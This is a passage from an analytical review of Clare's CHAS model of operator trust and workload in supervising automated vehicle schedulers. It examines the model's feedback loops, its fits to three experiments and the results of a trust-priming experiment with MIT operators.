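The multiplier also causes a problem when the operator is slowing the search, because multiplying a negative effect by a fraction brings it closer to zero. A fully trusting operator's few search tasks give an effect of −0.7 cells per second. At 95 percent utilization, the multiplier shrinks this to about −0.04, and the search speeds up. At 100 percent, the vehicles search at the scheduler's own 2.9 cells per second, faster than the average low performer's 2.4. There is no reason to think that real operators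 behave this way.

### Three feedback loops

Human value added feeds back into the search through the vehicles' speed, which is 2.9 cells per second plus the human value added. The area coverage rate is that speed times the share of the map still unsearched. Clare identifies three main feedback loops. In the lists below, the sign beside each quantity belongs to the arrow leading to it.

- Trust loop: area coverage rate → perceived performance (+) → performance gap (−) → perceived capability of the scheduler (−) → trust (+) → search task rate (−) → human value added (+) → area coverage rate (+)
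- Expectations loop: area coverage rate → perceived performance (+) → expected performance (+) → performance gap (+) → perceived capability (−) → trust (+) → search task rate (−) → human value added (+) → area coverage rate (+)
- Overload loop: search task rate → utilization (+) → overload multiplier (−) → human value added (+) → area coverage rate (+) → perceived performance (+) → performance gap (−) → perceived capability (−) → trust (+) → search task rate (−)

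The trust loop has three minus signs, so it is balancing. If the search slows down, the operator trusts the scheduler less and creates more search tasks, which speeds the search up again.

How well this loop works depends on how quickly trust adjusts. If trust starts at 83 percent and the search then runs 20 percent below expectations for two minutes, the average operator's trust, which has a time constant of 410 seconds, falls to 69 percent. The search task rate barely changes, from 1.96 to 2.07, and human value added rises only from −0.7 to −0.6 cells per second. A high performer's trust, which has a time constant of 60 seconds, falls to 37 percent, raising the search task rate to 3.6 and human value added to +1.5 cells per second.

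The expectations loop has two minus signs, so it is reinforcing. When the search slows down, the operator gradually expects less. The gap closes, trust recovers, the operator creates fewer search tasks and the search stays slow. Expectations change more slowly than perceptions, so a sudden slowdown first triggers the trust loop, and the expectations loop weakens that response over the next few minutes.

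Trust can also fall in the model when nothing has gone wrong. The area coverage rate drops as the unsearched ground runs out. At a steady 3.6 cells per second, it drops by about 10 percent every two minutes. The simulated operator's expectations adjust more slowly, so coverage falls short of them and the operator loses trust in a scheduler that is working exactly as before. Real operators could see on the map that little ground was left and might have allowed for it.

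The overload loop has four negative links, so it is reinforcing as well, but only while the search tasks speed up the search. For an operator whose effect is negative, the link from the multiplier to human value added changes sign, and the loop becomes balancing. Splitting the upside-down U was meant to prevent this kind of ambiguity.

The overload loop played little part in the 2010 missions. With average-mission values, an operator ten minutes into the mission would need to create more than six search tasks every two minutes to reach 70 percent. That would require trust below about 13 percent.

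### The tipping point

To see how the overload loop behaves, Clare ran the simulation twice and changed only the nonscheduling task load. Utilization stayed near 50 percent under the moderate load and above 75 percent under the high load, which might occur if the operator had to talk to the command center more often or study more video.

The busier operator covered somewhat less of the map. The search task rate climbed during the high run as the operator tried to make up for the slow search, but from about 150 seconds the harm from overload outweighed the benefit of the extra search tasks. Clare puts the tipping point of this run, above which working harder slowed the search, at about 80 percent utilization.

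Clare tested the model with two extreme inputs. When he multiplied the number of replans per search task by ten, utilization reached its cap, coverage fell and the simulated operator created even more search tasks. When he multiplied the operator's initial expectations by ten, the operator intervened constantly but covered little more of the map than usual, because utilization had passed 70 percent.

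In the model, the utilization at which one more search task starts to reduce human value added depends on the amount of prompted work. With the values for the average mission, this point is about 74 percent if nonscheduling work takes 40 percent of the operator's time, 80 percent if it takes half, and 86 percent if it takes 60 percent. The most the operator can add falls over the same range, from 1.7 cells per second to 1.1 and then 0.3. Designers therefore can't treat 80 percent as a safe limit for every mission.

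Rudolph and Repenning use "tipping point" in a more drastic sense. Their tipping point lies beyond the peak of the curve, at the level of stress where people can only just keep up with new interruptions. Past it, the growing backlog adds stress, which slows people down and makes the backlog grow further. In one of their simulations, new interruptions rose by 100 percent for one minute, and the system recovered. In another, they rose by 120 percent for one minute, and the system collapsed a few minutes later, well after the extra interruptions had stopped.

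By their account, a tipping point needs a backlog of unfinished work that eventually makes people perform worse. CHAS has no such backlog. A message that the operator is too busy to answer does not wait in a queue and add to the load later, because the nonscheduling load follows its straight line whatever the operator does. Overload can also do only limited damage, since the vehicles still search at least 2.9 cells per second when it has eliminated the operator's contribution. For these reasons, the busy run ended with somewhat lower coverage and not with a collapse. Real operators build up backlogs of messages and unidentified targets, so CHAS may understate the effects of overload.

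### Does more intervention help?

In CHAS, frequent intervention is harmful only through overload. The curve for human value added rises with every extra search task until it levels off at +2. Wang and Kosowski point out that this assumption is also built into a later MIT model of search missions, which uses a straight line instead of a logistic curve. They warn that the fitted numbers are specific to the experiments that produced them.

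The 2010 records support the assumption only over a limited range. The high performers created a search task about every 27 seconds on average, so the flat top of the curve at faster rates is mostly a guess. Earlier experiments with highly automated teams of vehicles had found that very frequent human intervention can worsen performance under some conditions.

Workload is one possible reason, and the scheduler can be another. In a decentralized algorithm, such as the auction in OPS-USERS, the vehicles need time to agree on a plan after each change. If an operator asks for another plan before they agree, they may start on assignments that they soon have to drop. It would then be better to leave them alone for a while, even if the operator has time to intervene. This is called neglect benevolence.

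Clare mentions that designers could use CHAS to study the settling time of decentralized algorithms. The present curve cannot represent settling time because it never turns downward. A modeler would need to add a second, negative effect that depends on the time since the last intervention, just as the model has an overload multiplier alongside the benefit of search tasks. Measuring that effect would take an experiment that sets how often operators intervene, since operators chose when to intervene in the 2010 missions.

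## How well the model fits three experiments

Clare used CHAS to simulate whole missions and compared the simulated operator with real ones in three experiments: the 2010 missions that the model's curves came from, a busier experiment on OPS-USERS, and a search-and-rescue simulation with ground robots. None of the experiments measured trust, so the comparison can test only the quantities that trust affects in the model, such as how often operators create search tasks.

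### Fitting the model to a group

Clare fitted the model to the average behavior of each group of missions. In the 2010 data, the groups were again low performers, high performers and all missions together. He started from a rough fit to the average of all operators, then used the optimizer in Vensim, his simulation software, to improve the fit for each group.

The optimizer runs a simulation, compares its area coverage, utilization, search task rate and replan rate with the recorded averages, then changes some of the inputs and repeats. It uses a version of Michael Powell's 1964 method, which improves the fit along one direction at a time and stops when no nearby set of values does better. A better set may exist further away, so the result can depend on the starting point.

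The optimizer adjusted six values for each group. The model's curves stayed the same for all three groups. Clare took the time per replan and the nonscheduling task load directly from the records.

| Fitted value | Low performers | All missions | High performers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting trust | 91% | 88% | 26% |
| Starting expectation (cells per second) | 4.0 | 9.8 | 6.25 |
| Time to perceive the search rate (seconds) | 220 | 150 | 210 |
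| Time for expectations to adjust (seconds) | 220 | 190 | 220 |
| Time for trust to adjust (seconds) | 445 | 410 | 60 |
| Replans per search task | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Clare reads these values as support for his hypothesis that high performers reached an appropriate level of trust sooner, and the trust time constants are consistent with it. He also concludes that high performers started with higher expectations and noticed changes in the search faster, but the support for this is weak. Their perception time is only 10 seconds shorter than the low performers', and the value for all missions together is shorter than both. The starting expectation for all missions together is 9.8 cells per second, well above the value for either group and more than three times the 2.9 that the scheduler achieves alone.

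The full set also includes the 23 missions in the middle, so its values need not lie between the other two. But the records contain no evidence that middling operators expected more and perceived faster than both the best and the worst. More likely, several combinations of the six values fit about equally well, and the optimizer stopped at one of them.

### Measuring the error

Clare reports several error measures for each output. The root mean square error is a typical distance between the simulated and recorded points, in the output's own units. The root mean square percent error is calculated the same way, but expresses each distance as a percentage of the recorded value. R-squared is the square of the correlation between the two series. A constant offset does not affect it, so a simulated curve that is always ten points too low can still have an R-squared of 1.

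Henri Theil, an economist, published a way to split the error into parts in 1966. If m is the simulated series and d the recorded one, the mean square error is:

MSE = (mean of m − mean of d)² + (SD of m − SD of d)² + 2 × (1 − r) × SD of m × SD of d

Here SD is the standard deviation and r is the correlation. Dividing each term by the MSE gives three shares that add up to 1:

- bias: the two series have different averages
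- variation: one series swings more widely than the other
- covariation: the series differ from point to point, although their averages and swings may match

A modeler wants a small error that consists mostly of covariation, because the other two shares point to something systematically wrong.

For area coverage across all 60 missions, the root mean square error is 5.4 percentage points. Bias accounts for 63 percent of the mean square error, variation for 10 percent and covariation for 27 percent. The simulated average is therefore 5.4 × √0.63 = 4.3 points away from the recorded one. The simulation ran too low for much of the early mission, then gained ground too quickly toward the end. It finished only 1.6 percent too high, so most of the error is not visible in the final figure alone. Bias was also the largest share of the error for low and high performers. Clare suggests that the simple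 search equation may need refinement for the early part of a mission.

### R-squared for all three experiments

The table gives Clare's R-squared values. "Search result" means area coverage in the first two experiments and victims found in the third. "Interventions" means search tasks in the first two and teleoperation (driving a robot by hand) in the third.

| Experiment and group | Search result | Utilization | Interventions | Replans |
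| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 missions: all | 0.977 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.041 |
| 2010 missions: low performers | 0.988 | 0.676 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| 2010 missions: high performers | 0.981 | 0.698 | 0.351 | 0.042 |
| Prompted replanning: every 30 seconds | 0.938 | 0.372 | 0.781 | input |
| Prompted replanning: every 45 seconds | 0.955 | 0.362 | 0.956 | input |
| Search and rescue: low teleoperation | 0.989 | no data | 0.227 | none |
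| Search and rescue: medium teleoperation | 0.993 | no data | 0.963 | none |
| Search and rescue: high teleoperation | 0.998 | no data | 0.801 | none |

### The 2010 missions

The good fits in the coverage column are very weak evidence that the model captures trust. Clare also ran a mission with an "obedient" operator, who accepted every plan and created no search tasks. A curve with no trust term and one fitted number, the vehicles' search speed, had an R-squared of 0.993 on that mission.

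Any two coverage curves that rise quickly and then flatten will correlate strongly. For example, the curves for the search speeds that Clare estimated for low and high performers end at 50 and 76 percent of the map, but sampled once a minute they have an R-squared of 0.99 with each other. A model could therefore predict the high performers' curve for the low performers and still appear to fit almost perfectly.

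The final coverage figures are more informative, and the simulation came within 2.7 percent of them in every group. But the curve that turns search tasks into search speed comes from these same groups, so a simulated operator who creates search tasks at a group's recorded rate should come close to that group's coverage.

The utilization fits have a similar weakness. Prompted work accounts for most of the fall in utilization, and the model takes that work as an input from the same missions. The lowest R-squared, 0.50 for all missions, is mainly due to the model representing prompted work as a straight line, which misses the busy first two minutes.

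Search tasks and replans are the only outputs that depend directly on simulated trust, and they fit worst. A flat line at the recorded average provides a baseline for judging the simulation. Its error equals the standard deviation of the data, which can be calculated from the published R-squared, root mean square error and Theil's shares. For replans in all missions, the flat line's error is at most 0.42 replans per two minutes, against 0.45 for the simulation. The flat line also does better in both of the smaller groups. For search tasks, the simulation does somewhat better than the flat line in all missions (an error of 0.33 against roughly 0.38) but not among low performers.

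Clare correctly emphasizes that the model reproduces the average rates and the differences between groups. The root mean square percent error for replans is 15 to 17 percent, so the simulated operators replan about as often as real ones. For search tasks, the error is 12 to 15 percent. By this measure, replans in all missions fit better than coverage, which has an error of 25 percent because the early coverage values are so small. A model also can't fairly be expected to reproduce every fluctuation in an average of 11 missions, and a low R-squared is unavoidable when the recorded rate hardly changes apart from noise.

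The fit may be good enough for a designer who wants to know roughly how often operators will replan. It is weaker evidence for the trust loop, because the optimizer set a separate starting trust for each group. Starting one group at 26 percent and another at 91 percent produces much of the difference in search tasks. The model's own contribution would be the change in the rates over the mission, which it fits poorly.

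### Prompted replanning

System dynamics modelers use a family member test to see whether a model can reproduce other instances of the same system. For this test, Clare used an OPS-USERS experiment that he and his supervisor, Mary Cummings, had reported in 2011. Its 31 operators, none of them from the 2010 experiment, each flew two 10-minute missions in random order. The system prompted them to look at a new schedule every 30 seconds in one mission and every 45 seconds in the other. They could not change the scheduler's objective function.

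The missions were designed to be demanding, with 20 targets to find instead of 10, vehicles that moved five times as fast, and 71 percent more chat messages. Operators spent about 45 percent of their time on nonscheduling work, far more than in 2010.

Operators with 30-second prompts were above 70 percent utilization for almost the entire mission. Those with 45-second prompts were above it only briefly at the start. Area coverage did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Search task creation started high and fell until about halfway through the mission. It then rose sharply with 30-second prompts but stayed down with 45-second prompts.

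The model needed one structural change because the system now prompted operators at fixed intervals. Clare replaced the equation for the replan rate with a constant taken from the data, which was 5.1 replans every two minutes for missions with 30-second intervals and 4.5 for missions with 45-second intervals. The close match between simulated and recorded replan rates therefore doesn't test the model's predictions. The shorter interval gave operators 50 percent more prompts but led to only 13 percent more replans, and in both conditions operators replanned more often than the system prompted them.

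Clare attributes the equal coverage to overload. In the simulation, operators with 30-second prompts were so busy that their extra interventions did less good. But with the parameters he used, simulated coverage had to be nearly equal whatever happened to trust and workload. He estimated the scheduler's own search speed at 30 cells per second, about ten times the 2010 value, but kept the limits on human value added at −1 and +2. The vehicles therefore search at 29 cells per second with the worst possible operator and 32 with the best. After 10 minutes these speeds give 98.5 and 99.0 percent coverage, and the two curves are never more than 4 points apart.

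The recorded result may have an equally simple cause. Simulated coverage ended about 3 percent too high, so real coverage must have been about 96 percent, which left operators little room to improve it.

The search task fits are the best in any OPS-USERS data, with R-squared values of 0.78 and 0.96, but Clare had refitted the relevant curves. In the text, he mentions changes to two parameters, the nonscheduling task load and the scheduler's search speed, but the appendices show that seven values in the model's curves also changed. For example, the trust curve became three times as steep, and its range widened from 1.9–8 to 0–12 search tasks per two minutes. A rise in trust from 36.5 to 40 percent cuts the search task rate from 8.4 to 6.0 in the new version, compared with a cut from 3.6 to 3.3 in the 2010 version.

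With two-minute intervals, a 10-minute mission has only five points on each search task curve. A model with this many adjustable values can match five points without being right about the cause. Some of the fitted values are also hard to believe for people. Expectations take 235 seconds to adjust in the 30-second condition and 60 seconds in the 45-second condition, although the same 31 people flew both. The time constant for trust is 1,550 seconds in one condition and 2,000 seconds in the other, although each mission lasts only 600 seconds.

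The model fits utilization badly, with R-squared values of 0.37 and 0.36. With 30-second prompts, recorded utilization rose slightly in the first half of the mission and then fell, while simulated utilization did the opposite. Clare attributes the mismatch to the model's use of a straight line for nonscheduling work, which misses the rises and falls in that work.

### Search and rescue with 24 robots

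The third experiment tested whether the model could describe a different system. Fei Gao and others at the lab had reported it in 2012. It used USARSim, a three-dimensional simulation of urban search and rescue, in which robots explored the inside of a building. Two people worked as a team to monitor 24 robots through their cameras and mark victims' positions on a map. The robots followed paths from an automated planner unless an operator drove one by hand.

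Each team completed three 25-minute trials. The building stayed the same, but the 34 victims were in different places each time. After each trial, both operators rated their workload on NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that covers six aspects of it. The analysis has 144 records, one per person per trial, which implies 48 people in 24 teams.

Operators spent more time driving robots in later trials (F(2,141) = 7.37, p < 0.001). In interviews, many said that the planner could not be trusted, complaining that robots kept returning to explored places and left others unexplored. Clare concludes that operators intervened more because they lost trust over the three trials. The interviews make this plausible, but practice could also explain the increase. By the third trial, operators had driven the robots for up to 50 minutes and already knew the building. The test also treats the 144 records as independent,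 although each person contributed three.

The researchers then grouped the records into six clusters by how often the operator used teleoperation over the trial. They dropped three clusters that contained only seven records in total. The remaining three had low, medium and high teleoperation use. Operators in the low cluster found significantly fewer victims than those in the other two (F(2,134) = 16.67, p < 0.001). The medium and high clusters did not differ significantly.

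The researchers sorted by behavior and then compared results, which is a better design than sorting the 2010 missions by area coverage. The direction of cause is still unclear, because operators also used teleoperation to mark victims, so finding more victims may have led to more teleoperation.

To apply CHAS, Clare replaced unsearched cells with unfound victims and search tasks with teleoperations. He simulated a single operator with 17 victims, half of the total, and ignored teamwork. He removed replanning and calculated workload by multiplying the number of teleoperations by a constant. All the curves needed new parameter values.

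The fits to victims found are excellent, with R-squared values of 0.989 to 0.998 and final errors of at most 1.2 percent. The warning about coverage curves applies here too, since the number of victims found also rises and levels off. In the teleoperation fits, which are more interesting, the model reproduced the medium group's rise and slower adjustment (R-squared 0.963) and the high group's early overshoot and slow decline (0.801), although not the high group's small oscillations. The low group's rate barely changed, and Clare reasonably argues that a model that followed its small fluctuations would be overfitting.

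Operators matter much more in this version than in the prompted missions. They can add up to 0.01 victims per second to the robots' own 0.011, so the simulated result depends on how useful their interventions are. In the simulation, the high group did no better than the medium group because it was overloaded for almost the whole mission. The workload ratings only partly support this explanation. The high group reported much more time pressure (F(2,134) = 68.37, p < 0.001 across the three clusters), but overall workload and the other five aspects did not differ significantly. Teleoperation may instead have diminishing returns, even for operators who are not overloaded.

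### Two accounts of trust from the same data

Gao, Clare and colleagues (2013), in *Modeling the Impact of Operator Trust*, fitted a simpler model to the same search-and-rescue data. Their model assumes that the operator immediately perceives the rate of finding victims and has constant expectations. Only the starting trust and the time constant for trust differ between the groups. The table compares these with the values in Clare's thesis. A trial lasts 1,500 seconds.

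| Teleoperation group | Starting trust, Gao and colleagues | Time constant, Gao and colleagues | Starting trust, Clare | Time constant, Clare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 95% | 5,400 s | 80% | 10,000 s |
| Medium | 60% | 3,600 s | 80% | 466 s |
| High | 15% | 1,800 s | 80% | 165 s |

According to the 2013 paper, operators who often drove robots had little trust from the beginning, whereas according to the thesis, all operators began with the same high trust and those who intervened most lost it fastest. Both models still fit the number of victims very closely. The paper's R-squared values are 0.985 to 0.998, and its final errors are at most 2.3 percent.

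Clare's hypothesis is about how fast trust adjusts, but good fits to performance can't show whether operators differ in how quickly their trust changes or in how much trust they start with. Asking operators one question about their trust before the first trial would have helped to tell these possibilities apart.

The thesis model fits the teleoperation data better for the medium group (R-squared of 0.963 against 0.809) and the high group (0.801 against 0.412), and about equally well for the low group. But it also had more values to adjust, including the delays in perception and expectations. Much of the difference in the high group comes from the first minutes, when operators quickly increased their teleoperation. In the thesis model, a collapse in trust causes this rise. Gao and colleagues thought it might be a start-up effect, and leaving out the first two minutes reduced their error for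 that group by 31 percent. Operators who are still getting used to the controls could produce the same rise without any change in trust.

Gao and colleagues chose the values by looking for a good fit, guided by what operators had told them. They do not claim that these two variables are the only or best ones to explain the differences, and they say that a fit to one data set is not enough to validate a model.

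### Fitting one mission at a time

A model can fit a group average without describing individuals well, so Clare also fitted CHAS to each of the 60 missions from 2010. For these fits, the optimizer could adjust nine values, which now included the time per replan and the two numbers that describe the nonscheduling load.

| Output | Mean R-squared | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Area coverage | 0.968 | 0.838 | 0.997 |
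| Utilization | 0.335 | 0.001 | 0.886 |
| Search task rate | 0.299 | 0.000 | 0.896 |
| Replan rate | 0.160 | 0.000 | 0.563 |

A more demanding check compared the final coverage in each simulation with the recorded figure. For a perfect model, plotting one against the other would give a line with a slope of 1. The slope was 0.753 and R-squared was 0.537, so the model accounted for only about half of the variation in final coverage, even with nine values tuned to each mission. Clare calls this a moderate correspondence.

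The model's equations cause some of the shortfall. Human value added cannot go much above 2 cells per second, which limits coverage to about 76 percent after 20 minutes, and an operator with complete trust still covers about 47 percent. The high performers' recorded average was 76.6 percent, so some of their missions must have exceeded the model's limit. The model also assumes that search tasks are equally useful whoever creates them. If an operator created many search tasks in poor places, the model could match the number of tasks or the coverage, but not both.

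The fitted values vary widely from mission to mission. Starting trust ranges from 0 to 100 percent, with a standard deviation of 37 points. The time constant for trust and the time to perceive the search rate both range from 1 second to 1,200 seconds, the length of the mission. These round extremes suggest that the optimizer reached the limits Clare had set. For missions at those limits, the data could not determine how fast the operator's trust or perception changed.

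### Sensitivity to the inputs

Clare tested the model's sensitivity by raising and lowering 21 inputs by 10 percent, one at a time, using the values for all missions as the baseline. The largest change in final coverage, 7 percent, came from the midpoint of the curve that turns search tasks into search speed. The scheduler's search speed had the next largest effect. All other inputs changed coverage by less than about 4 percent, including starting trust and the time for expectations to adjust, at about 3 percent each. Five inputs to the workload calculation had almost no effect on coverage because utilization never went above 70 percent.

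Mean utilization depended most on the starting level of nonscheduling work, followed by the number of replans per search task and the time per replan. Clare concludes that the model is fairly robust.

That conclusion holds only close to the baseline. A 10 percent change is much smaller than the range of values in the individual fits. Baseline starting trust is 88 percent, where the trust curve is almost flat, so reducing it by a tenth raises the initial search task rate only from 1.94 to 1.98. For a high performer who starts at 26 percent trust, the same reduction raises the rate from 4.8 to 5.1. The input that matters most, the midpoint of the search task curve, is among the least certain because that curve is based on three group averages.

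Clare simulated the model in steps of 0.125 seconds. Halving or doubling the step, or switching to another integration method, changed the results only in the fifth decimal place.

To represent differences between people, he then ran 1,000 Monte Carlo simulations, each with randomly drawn values for four inputs:

- the midpoint of the search task curve
- the starting level of nonscheduling work
- the time per replan
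- the number of replans per search task

Drawing the values from distributions based on the 2010 data produced a band of likely outcomes for each output over time. These bands could help a designer estimate, for example, what share of operators would become overloaded.

For all four outputs, the recorded averages mostly fell within the 50 percent band, the middle half of the simulations. This is a weak test, because an average over 60 missions should lie near the middle if the center of the simulations is about right. To test the band's width, Clare would have had to count how many individual missions fell inside it. About half should fall within the 50 percent band and 95 percent within the 95 percent band.

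The simulations also kept starting trust, starting expectations and the three time constants fixed, although the model is mainly about how people differ in these. The four inputs varied independently of one another, and each stayed constant throughout a mission. Clare points out that real characteristics may be correlated. For example, operators with low trust probably also begin with lower expectations.

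### Rebuilding the model

Wang and Kosowski rebuilt CHAS and got similar outputs. They printed their version of the stock and flow diagram but gave no error figures for the match, and they collected no new data on operators.

They also rebuilt a later MIT model of long missions and low workload, and note that the models they reviewed came essentially from one MIT group. They recommend the trust and workload equations as a starting point for builders of combat simulations.

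## The priming experiment: a test of the model's predictions

Clare fitted CHAS to three experiments whose results he already had. For the last test in his 2013 thesis, he first used the model to predict how three changes in training and displays would affect area coverage, then ran a new OPS-USERS experiment with 48 operators to check the predictions. Two of the changes were forms of priming, meaning information that raises or lowers operators' trust or expectations. The operators also rated their trust every two minutes, so he could now compare the model's assumptions about trust with what operators reported.

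### The predictions

Clare started every prediction from the values fitted to all the 2010 missions, then changed one input at a time. With the fitted values unchanged, the simulated operator covers 62.7 percent of the map.

To change operators' starting trust, he gave some of them a passage to read after the tutorial. Sixteen operators read six favorable comments that participants in the 2010 experiment had written about the scheduler, 16 read six unfavorable ones, and 16 read nothing. *In search of the optimum level of trust between human and machine* (2015), an article about the experiment in the magazine The Psychologist, quotes a favorable comment, "The system is easy to use and intuitive to work with," and an unfavorable one, "I did not always understand decisions made by the automated scheduler."

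To estimate the effect, Clare looked up how the twelve people who wrote these comments had rated their satisfaction with the scheduler's plans. The average rating in 2010 was 2.82 out of 5. Those who wrote favorable comments averaged 3.16, 12 percent higher, and those who wrote unfavorable ones averaged 2.16, 23 percent lower. He assumed that readers' starting trust would shift by the same percentages, from the model's baseline of 88 percent up to about 99 or down to about 68. This is a bold assumption, because reading a complaint is a much weaker influence than having the experience that led to it.

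The model predicts that lower initial trust helps because the scheduler's search is imperfect. The simulated operator creates hardly more search tasks at 68 percent trust than at 88 percent, so the difference appears a few minutes later. Simulated trust falls steeply early in the mission, and search tasks become much more frequent once it drops below about 45 percent. An operator who starts at 68 percent reaches that level in about three minutes, compared with four and a half for one who starts at 88 percent.

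To change operators' starting expectations, Clare added a plot of area coverage with a red reference line. Operators were told in training that the line was the average of earlier users. Half actually saw the average of the 2010 low performers, which ended at 53.2 percent coverage, and the other half saw the average of the high performers, which ended at 76.6 percent.

The fitted starting expectation was 56 percent higher for high performers than for low performers. Clare raised the baseline of 9.8 cells per second by the same percentage, so the simulated operator given the high priming line expects 15.3 cells per second, more than five times what the scheduler achieves alone. He assumed that the low priming line would change nothing.

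The third change affected how quickly operators perceived the search rate. Each operator flew one mission with an up-to-date plot and one with a plot delayed by 120 seconds. Clare set the model's perception time to 10 seconds without the delay and 130 seconds with it.

His five hypotheses were all about coverage:

- Unfavorable comments raise it by 9 percent compared with no comments.
- Favorable comments lower it by 4 percent compared with no comments.
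- Unfavorable comments raise it by 12 percent compared with favorable ones.
- The high reference line raises it by 8 percent compared with the low one.
- The delay lowers it by 5 percent.

These are relative changes, so 9 percent means about 6 percentage points of the map.

The model also implies that lowering an operator's trust or raising their expectations should lead them to create more search tasks. Each extra search task per two minutes, with the replans that go with it, adds about 8 points to utilization.

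### Operators and missions

The operators were 35 men and 13 women, all students or researchers at MIT, with an average age of 23. Five had military experience. After the same kind of training as in 2010, each operator flew two 20-minute missions, for a total of 96. The missions resembled the 2010 missions with changing orders.

Every two minutes, a small window popped up in which operators rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well the system was performing at that moment, how well they expected it to be performing, and how much they trusted the scheduler. They also rated their trust once after the practice session and filled in a standard 12-question trust survey at the end.

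### Results for all operators

The table compares the predictions with the results. The ratings column gives the change relative to operators who read no comments or, for the reference lines, to operators with the low line. The table uses the trust ratings from after the practice session.

| Condition | Change assumed in the model | Change in ratings | Predicted coverage | Measured coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
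| Unfavorable comments | starting trust −23% | trust −6% | 68.6% | 62.9% |
| No comments | none | | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Favorable comments | starting trust +12% | trust +14% | 60.3% | 62.4% |
| Low reference line | none | | 62.7% | 62.8% |
| High reference line | starting expectation +56% | expectations −6% | 67.5% | 63.2% |
| Up-to-date plot | perception time 10 s | not measured | 66.1% | 60.8% |
| Plot 120 seconds late | perception time 130 s | not measured | 63.1% | 65.1% |

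The baseline prediction was good. Operators who read no comments covered 63.7 percent of the map, one percentage point more than the model predicted. However, a guess that the new operators would do about as well as those in 2010 would have been just as close.

None of the three changes had the predicted effect on coverage across all operators.

Favorable comments about the scheduler raised operators' trust in it. After the practice session, operators who had read these comments gave higher trust ratings than those who had read nothing (p = 0.010) or criticism (p = 0.002). Unfavorable comments did not significantly lower trust (p = 0.420).

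Coverage was nearly identical in the three groups (F(2,41) = 0.016, p = 0.984). Operators who read criticism covered 0.5 points more than those who read praise, while the model predicted 8.3 points more. Based on the published standard deviations, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is about −6 to +7 points, which excludes the predicted difference even if each operator's two missions count as a single observation.

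This result doesn't rule out the model's link between trust and coverage, because the criticism lowered trust much less than Clare had assumed. Interpolating between his predictions to match the changes in trust that operators reported gives a difference of about 4 points, which is inside the interval.

Utilization averaged 47.8 percent after criticism, 46.7 percent after no comments and 44.8 percent after praise. The model implies this order, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.242).

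The criticism had one significant effect on performance, which was to increase mistaken strikes. Operators who had read criticism flew 11 of the 14 missions in which the operator destroyed a friendly target or destroyed a hostile one against orders. They also took longer to answer a chat question in the fifth minute, averaging 19.8 seconds against 12.3 for those who had read praise (p = 0.002). Clare suggests that they had less attention to spare and missed or misread the orders. CHAS has no variable for mistaken strikes, so a designer could not have used it to predict them.

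The high reference line backfired. Operators who saw it rated the system's performance lower than those who saw the low line, as Clare had intended, but they also had lower expectations (p = 0.032). The gap between expected and rated performance was similar in both groups (7.6 against 6.7 percent, p = 0.753), as was coverage (p = 0.961). Operators with the high line were much less confident in their own performance (2.02 against 2.88 out of 5, p < 0.001), and 79 percent of them described pressure or frustration in their written comments, compared with 13 percent of those with the low line.

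One reason may be that "expected performance" has two meanings. In CHAS it is a standard, the search rate that the operator thinks the team should reach. Operators could also read the pop-up question as asking for a forecast. An operator who is always below the red line may accept a high standard and still expect poor results.

Clare then reran the model with a 13 percent rise in expectations instead of 56 percent, and the new predictions fell within one standard error of the measured coverage. This is not evidence for the model, because the 13 percent is the difference between the two groups' performance gaps, which was not significant, and their expectations had moved the other way. A small enough change to the input will also always make the model predict almost no difference, which is what the experiment had found.

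Coverage was 4.3 points higher with the delayed plot, although the model had predicted it would be 3 points lower. Clare reports no significant difference (F(1,41) = 0.495, p = 0.486), but this test may be misleading. If the 96 missions count as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points, and the 4.3-point difference would be significant.

His test also adjusted for each operator's score on a questionnaire about how well people monitor their own learning, and it let the effect of the delay vary with that score. In such a test, the result for the delay alone can describe the delay's effect on a hypothetical operator with a score of zero.

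With the delay, operators also tracked known targets for less of the time (85.8 against 90.0 percent) and correctly relabeled fewer unknown targets (52.6 against 71.4 percent, p = 0.002). Perhaps the late plot made the team look further behind the reference line, so operators gave more attention to searching and less to the targets. But search tasks, replans and utilization did not differ significantly in the logs, so there is no direct evidence of this. The two missions also used different scenarios, which could explain the differences if one scenario was paired with the delay more often.

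Operators could also follow the search on the map's shaded overlay, so the delay may have changed their perception of the search much less than the model assumed.

### Frequent video-game players

Clare emphasizes a result from a subgroup. He classified the 18 operators who played computer or video games at least weekly as gamers and the other 30 as nongamers. Of the gamers, five had read criticism, seven had read nothing and six had read praise.

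Gamers began the missions with higher trust than nongamers (p = 0.024), but their trust fell to about the nongamers' level over the mission. Clare concludes that gamers are more prone to overtrust. Gaming frequency correlated weakly with average trust during the missions (correlation of 0.216).

Gamers who had read criticism covered 66.0 percent of the map, and those who had read praise covered 59.6 percent. This difference is the "10 percent" improvement, and it was only marginally significant (p = 0.086). The gamers who had read criticism also replanned more often (p = 0.015) and created more search tasks (p = 0.036), but they were not significantly busier. They behaved much like the high performers of 2010, as the dynamic hypothesis predicts.

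The analysis of gamers was not planned, and none of the five hypotheses concerns them. Clare gives two reasons for it, both from the data. Gaming was the strongest demographic predictor of utilization, and random assignment had put more of the frequent players in the group with the low reference line.

The operators could also have been divided by television viewing or military service, which Clare's survey covered. The only background measure that predicted coverage was the score on the learning questionnaire, and gaming frequency had almost no correlation with coverage (0.008). When an analyst can choose among several subgroups, one may show a difference by chance, so a p-value of 0.086 is weak evidence.

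The groups were also very small. The comparison was between 10 missions flown by only five people and 12 flown by six. A separate comparison of gamers with the low reference line reached significance (p = 0.046), with four people flying eight missions on each side.

The middle row gives the nongamers' figures, calculated from the published averages by subtracting the gamers from each comment group of 16 operators.

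| | Read criticism | Read praise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gamers | 66.0% (5 people) | 59.6% (6 people) |
| Nongamers | about 61.5% (11 people) | about 64.1% (10 people) |
| All operators | 62.9% (16 people) | 62.4% (16 people) |

The nongamers' difference was about 2.6 points in the opposite direction. Clare found no significant differences in their behavior or performance, although the comments affected their reported trust. He also found no significant difference in coverage, search tasks or replans between the 15 nongamers with the highest initial trust and the four with the lowest. With only four people in one group, that comparison could have missed a large difference.

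Clare offers two explanations for why only gamers responded, though the experiment was not designed to test either. Gamers may trust automation too readily and so have more to correct, or criticism may trigger a habit, learned from games, of manipulating automated characters until they do what the player wants.

### Does the gamer result match the prediction?

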